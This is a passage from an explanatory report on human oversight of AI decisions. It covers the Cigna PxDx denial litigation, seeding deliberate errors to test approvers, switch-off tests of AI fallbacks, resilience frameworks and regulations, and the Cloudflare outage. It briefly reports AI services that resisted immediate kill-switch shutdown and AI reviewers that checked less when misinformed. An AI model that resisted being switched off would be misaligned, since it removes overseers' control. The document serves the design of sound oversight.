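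Cigna disputes this account. Cigna (2023) says the process takes place after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care, and that it speeds up payments to doctors for common, relatively cheap procedures. On another page about the process, Cigna says it automatically pays 94 percent of the claims that go through PxDx. If that rate held in the two months ProPublica covered, the 300,000 denials came from about 5 million claims. But a high payment rate doesn't show that a doctor considered the other 6 percent, or that those denials were right.

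The accounts differ less on how claims reached the doctors. Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* relays Cigna's statement that a physician individually reviews each unmatched claim and receives no more than 50 at a time. That fits the former doctor's batch of 50, although patients who later sued Cigna allege batches of hundreds or thousands. The main dispute is over what the doctor did with each batch. At 1.2 seconds per claim, a doctor would finish 50 claims in one minute, spending less than half the three to five seconds per decision that a witness before Canada's parliament called "quasi-automation".

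Cost helps explain the design. Former executives told ProPublica that processing an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without checking them. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. An ordinary review would probably have cost more than that, so denying these claims was profitable only if the doctor spent almost no time on them.

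Cigna also estimated that only 5 percent of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. If 5 percent of the 300,000 patients appealed, about 285,000 denials stood without further review. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. Another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but seven months after the test an outside reviewer found that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

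Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary, and California law requires a licensed professional to make such denials. Cigna argued that it complied with both the plans and the law because its doctors used the system. In March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The court held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with the plan's plain language. It added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly can't even oversee the algorithm.

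The ruling came at a stage when a court has to assume that most of the patients' allegations are true, so the court did not find that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim. It also accepted Cigna's evidence that PxDx had not processed the claims of three of the six named plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named. Cigna said that every PxDx denial produces a particular letter and that these three plaintiffs had none. The three had no evidence to the contrary, which shows how hard it is for an outsider to discover who or what made a company's decision. Cigna (2025) notes in its formal reply that the court also dismissed every plaintiff's direct claim for unpaid benefits. The surviving claims concern Cigna's duties in running the plans and California's law on unfair competition.

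The case is not set for trial until 30 November 2027. One of the three remaining plaintiffs left on 12 August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). By late August, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs to ask permission to represent other patients as a class. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

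If the former employees are right, Cigna's reviewers easily met one of the four criteria, since they were qualified doctors. They also had formal authority to change the result. But they had no patient file in front of them and no time to consider one, and competence can't make up for that. Cigna denies that PxDx is an algorithm and describes it as software that matches codes. Whether the plan's promise was kept depends on whether a medical director made the decision, not on that label. But the label could matter a great deal under the AI Act or SB 947, which cover only certain kinds of software.

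### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

Ben Green argues that requirements like these can do harm. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and found that most rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which people generally can't do. The experiments on how well people judge AI proposals give that claim considerable support. Green also argues that these policies make bad systems easier to adopt, because an agency can defend an unreliable algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision. Neither the agency nor the vendor then has to show that the algorithm is good enough.

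Green would shift the burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the proposal and reject it.

A requirement for human judgment gives people something to enforce. The patients could challenge Cigna's process because their plans promised a decision by a medical director. Without that promise, they would have had to argue over whether each denial was medically right. The Uber drivers won because the court examined what the reviewers had done and counted a symbolic review against the company.

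This reply works only if the facts become known. The Cigna case followed a leak of internal documents, and more than three years later no court has decided what the doctors did. Green's objection therefore seems strongest against rules that an organisation can satisfy by appointing an overseer and writing a policy, and weaker against rules that let an outsider examine individual decisions and make the company prove that someone considered them. His proposal to require evidence in advance fits both kinds of rule, and would have required Cigna to explain how a doctor could judge a claim without the file.

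In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Eugene Yu Ji (2026) observes that research on oversight concentrates on the professional who uses the system. The person affected by the decision also needs to be able to understand and question it. The GDPR and the UK Act let people respond and contest the result. SB 947 gives a dismissed employee a notice and a description of the data, but no right to a second decision.

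### Blame for the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest person, even one who had little control over the system. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares that person to the part of a car designed to collapse in a crash, except that the person takes the damage and the technology keeps its reputation. Her examples include the Three Mile Island accident and the crash of flight 447. Something similar happened after an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

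The best reply is that an approver who answers for her decisions has a reason to make them carefully. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study in which having to account for decisions reduced over-reliance on automation. A doctor who could lose her licence for signing an unread denial can also tell a manager why she won't work faster. If nobody could blame the approver, her signature would mean even less than it does now. The Arizona case also supports this reply, since investigators concluded that the driver had been looking at her phone.

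Fear of blame can improve a decision only if the person has the means to decide well. One Cigna doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Spending three minutes on each would have taken about 6,050 hours, the full-time work of roughly 19 doctors over that period, so she could not have reviewed them properly however much personal responsibility she bore. She could have refused to sign, and may deserve some criticism for not doing so, but other people wrote the list and designed the process. Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had handled.

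The laws described here mostly place liability on the organisation. The GDPR binds the company that controls the data, the AI Act binds providers and the organisations that use their systems, and SB 947 binds the employer. The patients sued Cigna, not its doctors. Misplaced blame is therefore more likely to come from an employer's disciplinary process, a professional regulator or the press. ProPublica named three of the doctors and gave their totals. A company that wants to assign blame fairly should record who clicked the button and also who set the size of the queue and the time allowed for each case.

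## How to test the people who approve

An approval log may show that two people accepted 235 payments on Monday, but not whether either of them read an invoice. To find out, a company can study the statistics its software already collects, or put deliberate errors in the queue and count how many the approvers stop. The statistics cost the company almost nothing, but all the usual ones can look normal even when nobody is paying attention.

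### What the usual statistics hide

If approvers reject 3 percent of payments, they could be carefully checking an accurate AI's proposals, or they could be approving many of an inaccurate AI's errors without noticing them.

| Per 1,000 payments | Good AI, attentive approvers | Poor AI, inattentive approvers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong proposals rejected | 9 | 20 |
| Right proposals rejected | 21 | 10 |
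| Rejection rate | 3% | 3% |
| Wrong payments that go out | 1 | 80 |

A change in the approval rate is just as hard to interpret. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written changes to public software projects. The share they approved rose from 30.1 percent in their earlier reviews to 36.8 percent in their later ones. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient. Yu and colleagues think the reviewers were probably habituated, meaning they had stopped reacting to something they saw often. But they concede that the AI's code may have improved, in which case approving more of it was correct. Comments also fell by about a fifth as reviewers gained experience, but this doesn't settle the question, because a reviewer who approves a change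 has less to comment on.

A very short decision time suggests that the approver didn't check the proposal, since nobody can compare an invoice with a purchase order in 1.2 seconds. A long time is much weaker evidence of a careful review. In the same study, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while comments fell, probably because changes waited longer in a queue. Software can instead time how long a proposal is open on the screen, but the approver may be on the phone. Averages are misleading too, because an approver who averages 3 minutes may spend 10 seconds on each of nine payments and 28.5 minutes on the tenth.

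Faster review can also be harmless. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes an experiment in which a new screen helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models why too little checking can look like efficiency. Suppose a worker thinks the AI is wrong a tenth as often as it is, finding an error takes an average of 5 minutes, and an error that gets out sets work back 10 hours. If the AI is wrong more than about 8.5 percent of the time, the worker appears to save about 12 minutes per task compared with someone who knows the true error rate, but loses 33.5 minutes once the extra errors are counted. Lijo tested the idea on AI reviewers. When he told a reviewer that the drafting AI made a tenth of its actual errors, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures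 in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. People may react differently than AI reviewers did.

The edit rate is how often approvers change a proposal before accepting it. An edit proves that the approver did something, but she may only have corrected a supplier's name, and edits can make a proposal worse, as many of the demand planners' changes did. A low edit rate may also just mean that the AI's proposals are good. A record of which documents the approver opened is more useful, because she can't have checked an invoice she never saw. But she may open a document without reading it, and she has more reason to do that if her manager starts counting clicks.

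When a second person reviews the same payments, high agreement can be a bad sign. The two approvers in the invented department would agree on about 90 percent of payments if they judged them independently, and on all of them if they both approved everything without looking. The 90 percent is mostly coincidence, since two people who each rejected payments at random, at the approvers' usual rate of 6.1 percent, would agree on about 89 percent.

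Careful reviewers can also disagree about what counts as an error. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labeled the risk of 125 actions by AI agents. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, suggests a better comparison. Someone with enough time and resources re-examines past cases to establish the right answers, and the company compares those answers with what reviewers catch under their normal workload. This is difficult because missed errors are rare. In the invented example, about 0.85 percent of the payments that approvers accept are wrong, so a thorough audit of 500 accepted payments would find only about 4 misses.

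### De facto autonomy

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, working draft, September 2026) proposes that banks classify their AI agents by de facto autonomy, the freedom an agent has in practice, rather than by what company policy allows. It defines five tiers, from T0, where the agent only reads and suggests, to T4, where it acts within fixed limits without prior approval. At T2, a person approves every material action and sees exactly what it will affect. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

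Under this proposal, a bank that claims T2 needs evidence that people take time over approvals and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. Having an approval button in the software isn't enough. If the logs show that people approve reflexively, the agent counts as T3, whatever the software's settings. The bank then has to show that its staff can take over competently when the agent hands them a problem. An independent assessor would also need the bank's approval logs, because no outside test can show how its staff behave.

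This classification is more accurate than one based on settings, but T3 may be too generous. A T3 agent should recognise when it needs help. An agent designed for constant approval may have no such function, so if its approvers stop reading, nobody is checking its uncertain cases. Hsu and colleagues set no thresholds for reflexive acceptance, and say that the link between the statistics and the tiers needs field testing.

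The draft proposes habituation tests, in which the software occasionally shows an approver a planted error and records whether she catches it. It reports no results from such a test.

### The airport precedent

Airports already test their baggage screeners this way. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a system that inserts pre-recorded images of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of real bags. Many countries require it. The software records whether the screener spots each threat and gives her frequent feedback, which she would seldom get otherwise because real bombs are rare. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

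Screeners at the European airport in the study detected 88 percent of the projected threats. That figure probably overstates how many real threats they would find, because some of the images look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images, and they judged 34 percent unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects. Others were in places where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 65 percent of the images unrealistic when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8 percent when it was in a bag.

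The hit rate is better for comparing screeners, since those who do well on projected threats also tend to do well on a separate certification test. The hit rate can also show which threats are hard to find. The researchers calculated how often screeners missed each threat image over a year, using an average of about 375 appearances per image. A payments department could do the same for its seeded errors to find out whether a missed error was hard for everyone or only for one approver.

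Reid and colleagues recommend injecting known-bad outputs into the approval queue. *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option. The closest reported use of such tests with AI proposals is Anthropic's study of seeded dangerous commands, but it tested people hired for the study, not approvers doing their usual work. No company seems to have reported results for its own approvers in live work in the research literature of 2025 and 2026, though some companies may run these tests without publishing them. More broadly, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on human oversight of AI is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks.

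### Seeding errors in a payment queue

The invented department could start by collecting wrong payments from its own history, including those that someone caught in time. For each test, it could copy a real invoice and change one thing. It might repeat an invoice it has already paid, or replace Harlow Print's account number and attach a plausible letter. The software would present the payment as an ordinary proposal, with the AI's usual summary. A payment is harder to fake than an X-ray because the approver can look up the supplier, the order and earlier emails. If those records don't fit the story, she may catch the test for a reason that would not exist in a real fraud.

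The software must block a seeded payment even if the approver approves it. The safest place for the block is the connection to the bank, which every payment passes through, and a tester should confirm that it works before the first live test. The software must also keep seeded payments out of the ledger and the cash forecast. If the approver decides to call Harlow Print about its new account, she should be able to find out that the payment is a test before she alarms a real supplier. Her decision to call counts as a detection. Tests of decisions about people should use invented applicants or claimants, so that no real person waits for an answer because of a test.

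Testing approvers in secret gives a more natural result the first time, but approvers who discover a hidden test may reasonably wonder what else the company is hiding. It seems better to tell them that tests occur, why, and who will see the results, but not when the tests will happen. After an approver decides on a payment seeded with an error, the software shows them that it was a test and what was wrong with the payment. The person who chooses the errors should not be one of the approvers.

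An approver's score has to include false alarms as well as detected errors. The department can calculate the false-alarm rate from real payments, because clerks investigate each rejection anyway. The software should also compare the approver's stated reason with the actual error, since she could reject a duplicate invoice because she doubts the supplier's address, without noticing the duplication.

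### What 50 seeded errors can show

If the approvers stop 30 of 50 seeded errors, their detection rate is 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 46 to 72 percent. Stopping 120 of 200 gives the same rate, but the larger sample narrows the interval to about 53 to 67 percent.

At an error rate of 2 percent, the department would see 50 natural errors in about 2,500 payments, which is ten working days at 250 reviews a day. Identifying those errors would be harder than waiting for them, because someone would have to investigate all 2,500 payments. At 10 minutes each, that would take more than 400 hours. If the AI made a tenth as many errors, the department would need 25,000 payments and 100 working days, so seeding becomes more useful as AI improves.

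The total is less informative than the results for each kind of error.

| Seeded error | Number | Stopped | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate invoice | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Amount differs from the order | 15 | 11 | 73% |
| Fraudulent change of bank account | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| All | 50 | 30 | 60% |

In this invented result, the approvers are fairly good at finding duplicates and bad at finding the errors that cost the most. The interval for bank-account changes runs from about 7 to 45 percent, so even 15 tests show a serious problem. The total score also depends on the mix of errors. If 30 of the 50 errors had been bank-account changes, with 10 of each other kind, the same approvers would have stopped only about 21. A company could therefore raise its score by seeding easy errors. A single autonomy tier for the whole department would also hide the difference, because the approvers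 do review duplicates but miss most fraudulent account changes.

### Rare errors and raised vigilance

The main difficulty with seeding is that it makes errors more common, which changes how people search. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments on this effect. People detect a smaller share of targets when 2 percent of images contain one than when 50 percent do. At 2 percent, they also raise fewer false alarms, decide faster that nothing is there, and look at fewer objects in each image. The effect gets stronger as targets become rarer still, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Reading an invoice is a different task from these visual searches, but an approver who has seen 200 correct payments in a row has a similar reason to stop looking early.

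This is also a reason to distrust laboratory detection rates. In most of the experiments on approval screens and explanations, between a fifth and a half of the AI's answers were wrong, compared with one in 50 in the invented department. Medicine has the same problem. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, three or four in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer have it, while half the images in the usual laboratory task contain a target.

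The faster the department seeds errors, the more the test raises the share of wrong proposals. Seeding five errors a day finishes 50 in two weeks but nearly doubles the share, from 2 to 3.9 percent. Seeding one a day takes ten weeks and raises the share to only 2.4 percent. If the AI were wrong 0.2 percent of the time, even one seeded error a day would triple the share.

The department can check whether the test has made people more suspicious. If approvers start rejecting more correct payments once the tests begin, they have probably become stricter, and their usual detection rate is lower than the measured one. The department can also alternate between months with one seeded error a day and months with five. If approvers catch a much larger share of errors in the months with five, they probably catch a smaller share without seeding than in either kind of month.

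Raised vigilance is a problem for measurement, but it is one of the reasons airports project threats. A company could likewise seed errors continuously. The results would then describe how the department normally works, at least for errors that resemble the seeded ones. Fifty reviews cost about €200 in approvers' time, plus the work of preparing the errors, so this is cheap if it stops even one fraudulent payment. But the extra attention might not last. Hsu and colleagues say it is an open question whether tests of complacency predict how people respond to unusual cases in real operations.

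### Who is responsible for a missed error

A manager who sees that an approver missed 40 percent of the seeded errors may want to discipline her. The airport rules encourage this, because a screener with a low hit rate is sent for retraining while the queue and the machine stay as they are. In the invented results, however, both approvers could be missing the bank-account changes because the screen never shows the supplier's old account number, which retraining wouldn't fix. If they catch most errors in the morning and few after 4 p.m., the likely cause is workload. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum review load for each person. When the queue exceeds it, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or add reviewers.

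Small samples also make comparisons between individual approvers unfair. If one approver stops 18 of 25 seeded errors and another stops 12 of 25, the difference may be due to chance. Two equally good approvers would show a gap at least that large more than one time in ten.

Punishment also encourages people to manipulate the result. An approver can raise her detection rate by becoming stricter. If both approvers became as strict as the strictest ones considered earlier, they would make about 49 mistaken rejections instead of 12 in their 250 daily reviews. Approvers can also warn each other when a test appears. And if an approver can lose her job over a missed test, she has a reason to hide a real mistake while the bank might still be able to recover the money.

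Hsu and colleagues say that such tests need labour protections and safeguards against punitive misuse, but don't specify them. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) calls for explicit protection for staff who slow the work down to raise a concern. It cites a study of 51 manufacturing teams in which teams whose members felt safe speaking up also did more to learn from their work. That study didn't involve AI or seeded errors, and the link may not be causal.

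One reasonable arrangement is to show each approver's results only to her at first and give her manager the team's results. If one approver keeps missing errors that colleagues with the same screen and workload catch, she probably needs training or different work. The manager should see the detection rate beside the queue length and any speed targets, because a target of 60 decisions an hour allows only one minute for a review that takes three.

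## Whether operations continue when the AI is removed

Seeded errors show whether approvers notice a wrong payment. An approver who notices one also needs another way to get the supplier paid. In a removal test, the company switches the AI off to find out whether there is another way.

This test matters for decision authority because people can freely refuse an AI's proposals only if operations can continue without them. The invented department's four clerks can prepare 200 payments a day at 9 minutes each, so the approvers can refuse up to half of the AI's 400 daily proposals before invoices start to pile up. Replacing all of the AI's work would take 60 hours of clerk time a day, and the department has only 30. The approvers therefore have real authority over individual payments, but nobody in the department has much authority over whether to keep using the AI.

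### Three ways to remove the AI

The easiest way to test whether operations continue is to make the AI fail on purpose in the automated tests that developers run on their software. *BCP for AI*, a developer's blog post about an open-source financial assistant called Genie, describes a test that crashes the AI that gives investment advice, then checks that a simple program without AI answers within a time limit. The test also checks that the answer includes a notice about the limited service and that the log records both the failure and the recovery. It runs on every proposed change to the code, because nobody uses the fallback until an emergency and small changes can break it unnoticed.

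A test for accounts payable could stop the AI halfway through an invoice and check that the invoice appears in the clerks' queue, with no half-finished payment left behind. This takes seconds, but it doesn't show whether there are enough clerks to empty the queue. *BCP for AI* recommends that a payment fallback refuse new payments and ask customers to try again in five minutes. That is prudent for a short outage, but after three days the software would still pass its test even though it was making no payments.

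Switching the AI off for a set period tests the people as well as the software. In a live test, clerks handle real invoices without AI, and a manager ends the test early if too many payments become overdue. In a parallel test, the AI keeps running the service while a clerk prepares some of the same invoices without seeing its proposals. One clerk would need a full day to prepare fifty invoices. The parallel test doesn't put suppliers at risk of late payment, and it compares the clerk's accuracy with the AI's on the same invoices. But it doesn't show how the department would handle 400 invoices a day without the AI, so the company also needs a live test.

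A live test may also show that the AI is hard to switch off. In *How AI is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency*, Leach (2026) reports that several security chiefs tested their kill switches and found that some AI services wouldn't stop immediately, so staff had to isolate them step by step. Leach works for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and wrote the article with contributions from Rubrik, which sells recovery software.

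The most demanding approach is to give every consequential step a permanent path designed to work without AI. For example, a clerk can read an invoice, find the order with an ordinary search and enter the payment on a standard screen. If the software separates the AI from execution, her payment passes through the same approval gate and bank connection as the AI's. However, such a path can depend on AI without anyone realising it. For instance, an AI may sort the inbox where invoices arrive or power the search that finds the orders. Switching off every AI component at once, at least in a test copy of the system, would expose these dependencies.

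### What counts as passing

The company should set its pass marks before the test, or it will be tempted to accept whatever happens. The mark for delay is the company's impact tolerance, the most disruption it has decided it can accept. The marks below are invented examples.

| Criterion | What to measure | Pass mark in the invented department |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Invoices that someone has paid, rejected or knowingly postponed | Every invoice, with none lost between the AI and the clerks |
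| Correctness | Wrong payments among those that go out | At most 2.5 percent, compared with about 1.2 percent normally |
| Delay | Overdue payments | Never more than 600 |
| Records | Preparer, approver, evidence and effect of each payment | As complete as for an AI proposal |
| Return to normal | Duplicate payments, and time to clear the backlog | No duplicates, and no backlog after five working days |

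Correctness is the hardest to establish. If an auditor examined 600 payments made during a test and found 7 wrong, the 95 percent confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 0.6 to 2.4 percent. That result would be just enough to show that the department had met its target, but not a much stricter one.

The return to normal is easy to forget because the emergency seems to be over. When the AI restarts, it may propose paying invoices that are still in the inbox but that clerks have already paid by hand. The application can reject those duplicates only if the clerks entered the invoice numbers in the ledger. Leach adds that a company has not recovered until it has checked the AI's behaviour, even if the AI is back online. The department can check it by running the restarted AI on the invoices paid by hand and comparing its proposals with what the clerks did.

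### How long the invented department lasts

If *a* payments fall due each day, people can prepare *h* of them without AI, and the company tolerates at most *T* overdue payments, it reaches its limit after

T / (a − h) days

If 400 payments are due each day, staff can prepare 200 by hand, and the organization can tolerate a backlog of 600, the backlog will reach that limit in 600 / (400 − 200), or three days. Small changes in staffing or workload greatly change this time.

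| Situation | Prepared by hand each day | Added to the backlog each day | Days until 600 are overdue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four clerks | 200 | 200 | 3 |
| One clerk is ill | 150 | 250 | 2.4 |
| The clerks are out of practice and take 15 minutes each | 120 | 280 | 2.1 |
| Month end, with 600 payments due each day | 200 | 400 | 1.5 |
| Six clerks | 300 | 100 | 6 |
| Eight clerks | 400 | 0 | No limit |

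If the approvers also prepared payments and each approved the other's, they could add about 25 a day, but this would postpone the limit by less than half a day. The calculation assumes that every payment is due on the day its invoice reaches the queue. If suppliers allow 30 days and the company normally pays early, much of the backlog isn't overdue yet and the department has longer.

When the AI restarts, it can draft proposals for all 600 waiting invoices at once, but the approvers can review only 50 a day beyond their usual 250, and only if they give up their random checks of small payments. If the clerks worked through invoices in order of arrival during the outage, about 375 of the 600 left would be above the €333 review threshold. Reviewing them would take seven and a half working days, and the department would miss its own five-day mark. If the clerks prepared the larger payments first,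 only 150 of those left would need review, which would take three days, and the other 450 could go out on the AI's first day back. Deciding on this order in advance costs nothing and would shorten the review of the backlog by four and a half days.

At €40 an hour, the four additional clerks needed to operate indefinitely without the AI cost €1,200 a day. The company probably bought the AI to employ fewer clerks, so full independence from it would mean giving up most of that saving. Two additional clerks would cost €600 a day and double the time the company can operate without the AI, to six days. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely a long outage is and how much the company values being able to reject the AI when there is no outage.

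### Shelby's framework

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) offers a method for deciding which uses of AI need this kind of preparation. Shelby argues that most AI governance is about whether a system is trustworthy, meaning safe, fair and well documented. A system can have all those qualities and still bring a service to a halt when it fails.

The company first lists every AI component that each important service relies on, including those hidden inside purchased software. It then rates each component by how critical it is and how the service could continue without it. A component is "substitutable" if the company could switch to another model or supplier with acceptable effort, "degradable" if the service could fall back to a reduced or non-AI path within its impact tolerance, and "irreducible" if the service has no workable fallback. Shelby sorts the results into four tiers.

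| Tier | AI component | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Critical and irreducible | Tell the board, plan for the supplier's failure and work to create a fallback |
| 2 | Critical but degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for working without it, and rehearse |
| 3 | Less critical and irreducible | Contain it, and watch for critical services starting to rely on it |
| 4 | Less critical and substitutable | Monitor it in the ordinary way |

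The invented department's AI belongs in Tier 2 for an outage of up to three days and in Tier 1 for a longer one, so a tier means little without a duration. Staffing can also change the tier. Shelby gives the example of a customer-service assistant backed by a staffed contact centre. The assistant is in Tier 2, but the company may be tempted to shrink the contact centre, which would move the assistant towards Tier 1 without any change to the software. In another example, a company replaces its fixed rules for monitoring transactions with a machine-learning model and then scraps the rules, which it could have kept up to date as a fallback.

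Shelby's central claim is that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". Companies often name human oversight as their protection against AI failure. Shelby counts that oversight as a control only if it is staffed, the staff can still do the work without AI, and they practise often enough. If any of these conditions is not met, Shelby considers the fallback fictional and the component irreducible, regardless of what the company has recorded in its register.

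The claim is persuasive, and the backlog calculation illustrates it. The plan "clerks will process payments manually" works for three days with four clerks and for two days with two. The claim may be slightly too strict, since clerks who haven't practised can still prepare some payments, an assumption used in the table's 15-minute row. The framework is untested. Its examples are invented, its ratings are qualitative, and Shelby gives no figures for how many companies have fictional fallbacks.

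### What financial regulators require

Shelby borrows the term "impact tolerance" from UK financial regulation. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) applies its rules to banks, building societies, insurers, exchanges and larger investment firms, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra. The FCA's *SYSC 15A Operational resilience* requires these firms to identify their important services, set an impact tolerance for each, and document the people, processes and technology behind it. They must test whether they could stay within the tolerance during a severe but plausible disruption, and one scenario they should consider is losing a critical supplier's service. The tolerance should be suitable for peak demand, which in the invented department means planning for a day and a half instead of three days.

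The rules don't mention AI, though Shelby reports that the FCA has said they apply to it as to any other technology. They also don't require firms to switch anything off, because the guidance on testing plans recognises paper exercises and simulations as well as tests on live systems. A paper exercise would show that four clerks working 7.5 hours each can prepare 200 payments, without revealing that two of them no longer have access to the payment screen. The guidance also says that a firm should usually resume a degraded service only if doing so is better for its clients and the financial system than staying closed until the problem is fixed. Manual processing that sends many payments to the wrong accounts would fail that condition even if it cleared the queue.

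Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial companies to test their continuity plans at least once a year, keep records of what they did before and during a disruption, and reconcile their data when they recover. For technology that supports critical functions, they also need tested plans for leaving the supplier, which must consider both failure of the service and a decline in its quality. The EU's *Article 25 Testing of the ICT business continuity plans* (2024) sets detailed rules for the tests, which must challenge the plan's assumptions and check that staff can respond. When a company tests a switch to backup systems, it must verify that critical functions can run on them for a "sufficient period" and that normal operation can resume. The article doesn't define that period, and the backup may be another computer system, possibly with another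 AI.

Together these rules cover most of the criteria for passing, but they apply only to financial companies. A manufacturer's accounts-payable department doesn't have to follow them, and even a bank may not count paying its own suppliers as an important service to clients.

No recognised standard seems to prescribe a test that removes the AI for a set period and has defined pass marks. The closest is an action in generative AI guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *GV-6.2-006*. It advises organisations to establish policies for testing fallbacks, which may be manual. In India, a Reserve Bank committee recommended in August 2025 that financial companies include AI in their continuity plans and hold periodic drills, according to Mondaq's *RBI's move toward ethical and responsible AI in financial sector*. DSCI's *Brief on RBI's Draft Guidance on Regulatory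 Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that, under the June 2026 draft, a model's risk tier would determine its continuity planning.

None of these documents reports how a company performed without its AI. The FCA requires firms to keep test records for at least six years and provide them on request, but it doesn't require them to publish the results. *BCP for AI* claims that fallbacks raise the uptime customers experience on a day when a supplier has problems from about 95 to 99.5 percent, but it gives no data and doesn't name the teams involved.

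### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, whose network delivers about a fifth of the world's websites, took ChatGPT offline. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) puts the downtime at about five and a half hours and says Claude reportedly had problems too. If the invented department had lost its AI for that long during a working day, about 293 payments would have fallen due. The clerks could have prepared about 147 of them, leaving about 146 late, well within the tolerance of 600.

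In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Prince (2025), Cloudflare's chief executive, explains that a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file used by the company's bot detection, and that the software routing traffic crashed when it read the larger file. The cause was unrelated to AI models at OpenAI or Anthropic. A simple switch-off test would not reveal several of the details in his account.

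For a while the network kept failing and recovering because Cloudflare generated the file every five minutes, and it was sometimes good and sometimes bad. This misled the engineers into suspecting an attack. A department in the same position wouldn't know whether to start working by hand or wait, so its plan should state who decides and after how long.

The outage also kept some people from reaching systems that were working normally. Cloudflare sells a login service that companies put in front of their internal applications, and most people who tried to log in through it during the first hour and a half got an error page. Those who had already logged in were unaffected. If the clerks' manual payment screen were behind the same login service, the outage could have made both the AI and its fallback unavailable.

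Cloudflare restored most traffic by 14:30 UTC, but so many customers then tried to log in to its control panel that the panel became hard to reach again from 14:40 to 15:30.

The outage also weakens the case for relying on a second AI supplier, because it is good evidence that competing suppliers' services can fail at the same time. A company that used ChatGPT with Claude as its backup might have lost both, since both depended on Cloudflare. The reports mainly concern websites and apps, so software connected directly to the models may have fared better. The reports also don't describe how the affected companies coped, so they don't show whether any company's fallback worked.

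### What passing leaves open

A department that passes the removal test has shown that it can replace the AI, but not that its people decide well while the AI is running. With eight clerks, the invented department could continue indefinitely without AI, and its approvers might still accept every proposal unread on an ordinary day. Conversely, careful approvers may stop most wrong payments in a department that couldn't last a week without AI. A company therefore needs to run both the removal test and a test with seeded errors, even if it does well on one.

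An outage test also misses an AI that keeps running but becomes less accurate. Suppose the share of wrong proposals rises from 2 to 10 percent because many suppliers adopt a new invoice format. If the approvers review 300 payments a day, including 50 random checks, and their detection rate stays at 60 percent, the number of wrong payments sent rises from about 4 to 22 a day. Nothing stops working, so no continuity plan takes effect. Similarly, in the Cloudflare incident, customers on an older version of the system saw no errors, but a machine-learning model gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots would have turned away many real people.

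Shelby proposes extending impact tolerances to correctness, so that the company decides in advance how inaccurate the AI can become before it counts as having failed. The company can measure accuracy by regularly giving the AI cases with known answers. In the invented department, if the approvers read the invoices, their rejections would also rise from about 18 to 32 a day, which a manager could notice within a week. Shelby acknowledges that monitoring is harder when an outside supplier runs the model and can change it without notice.

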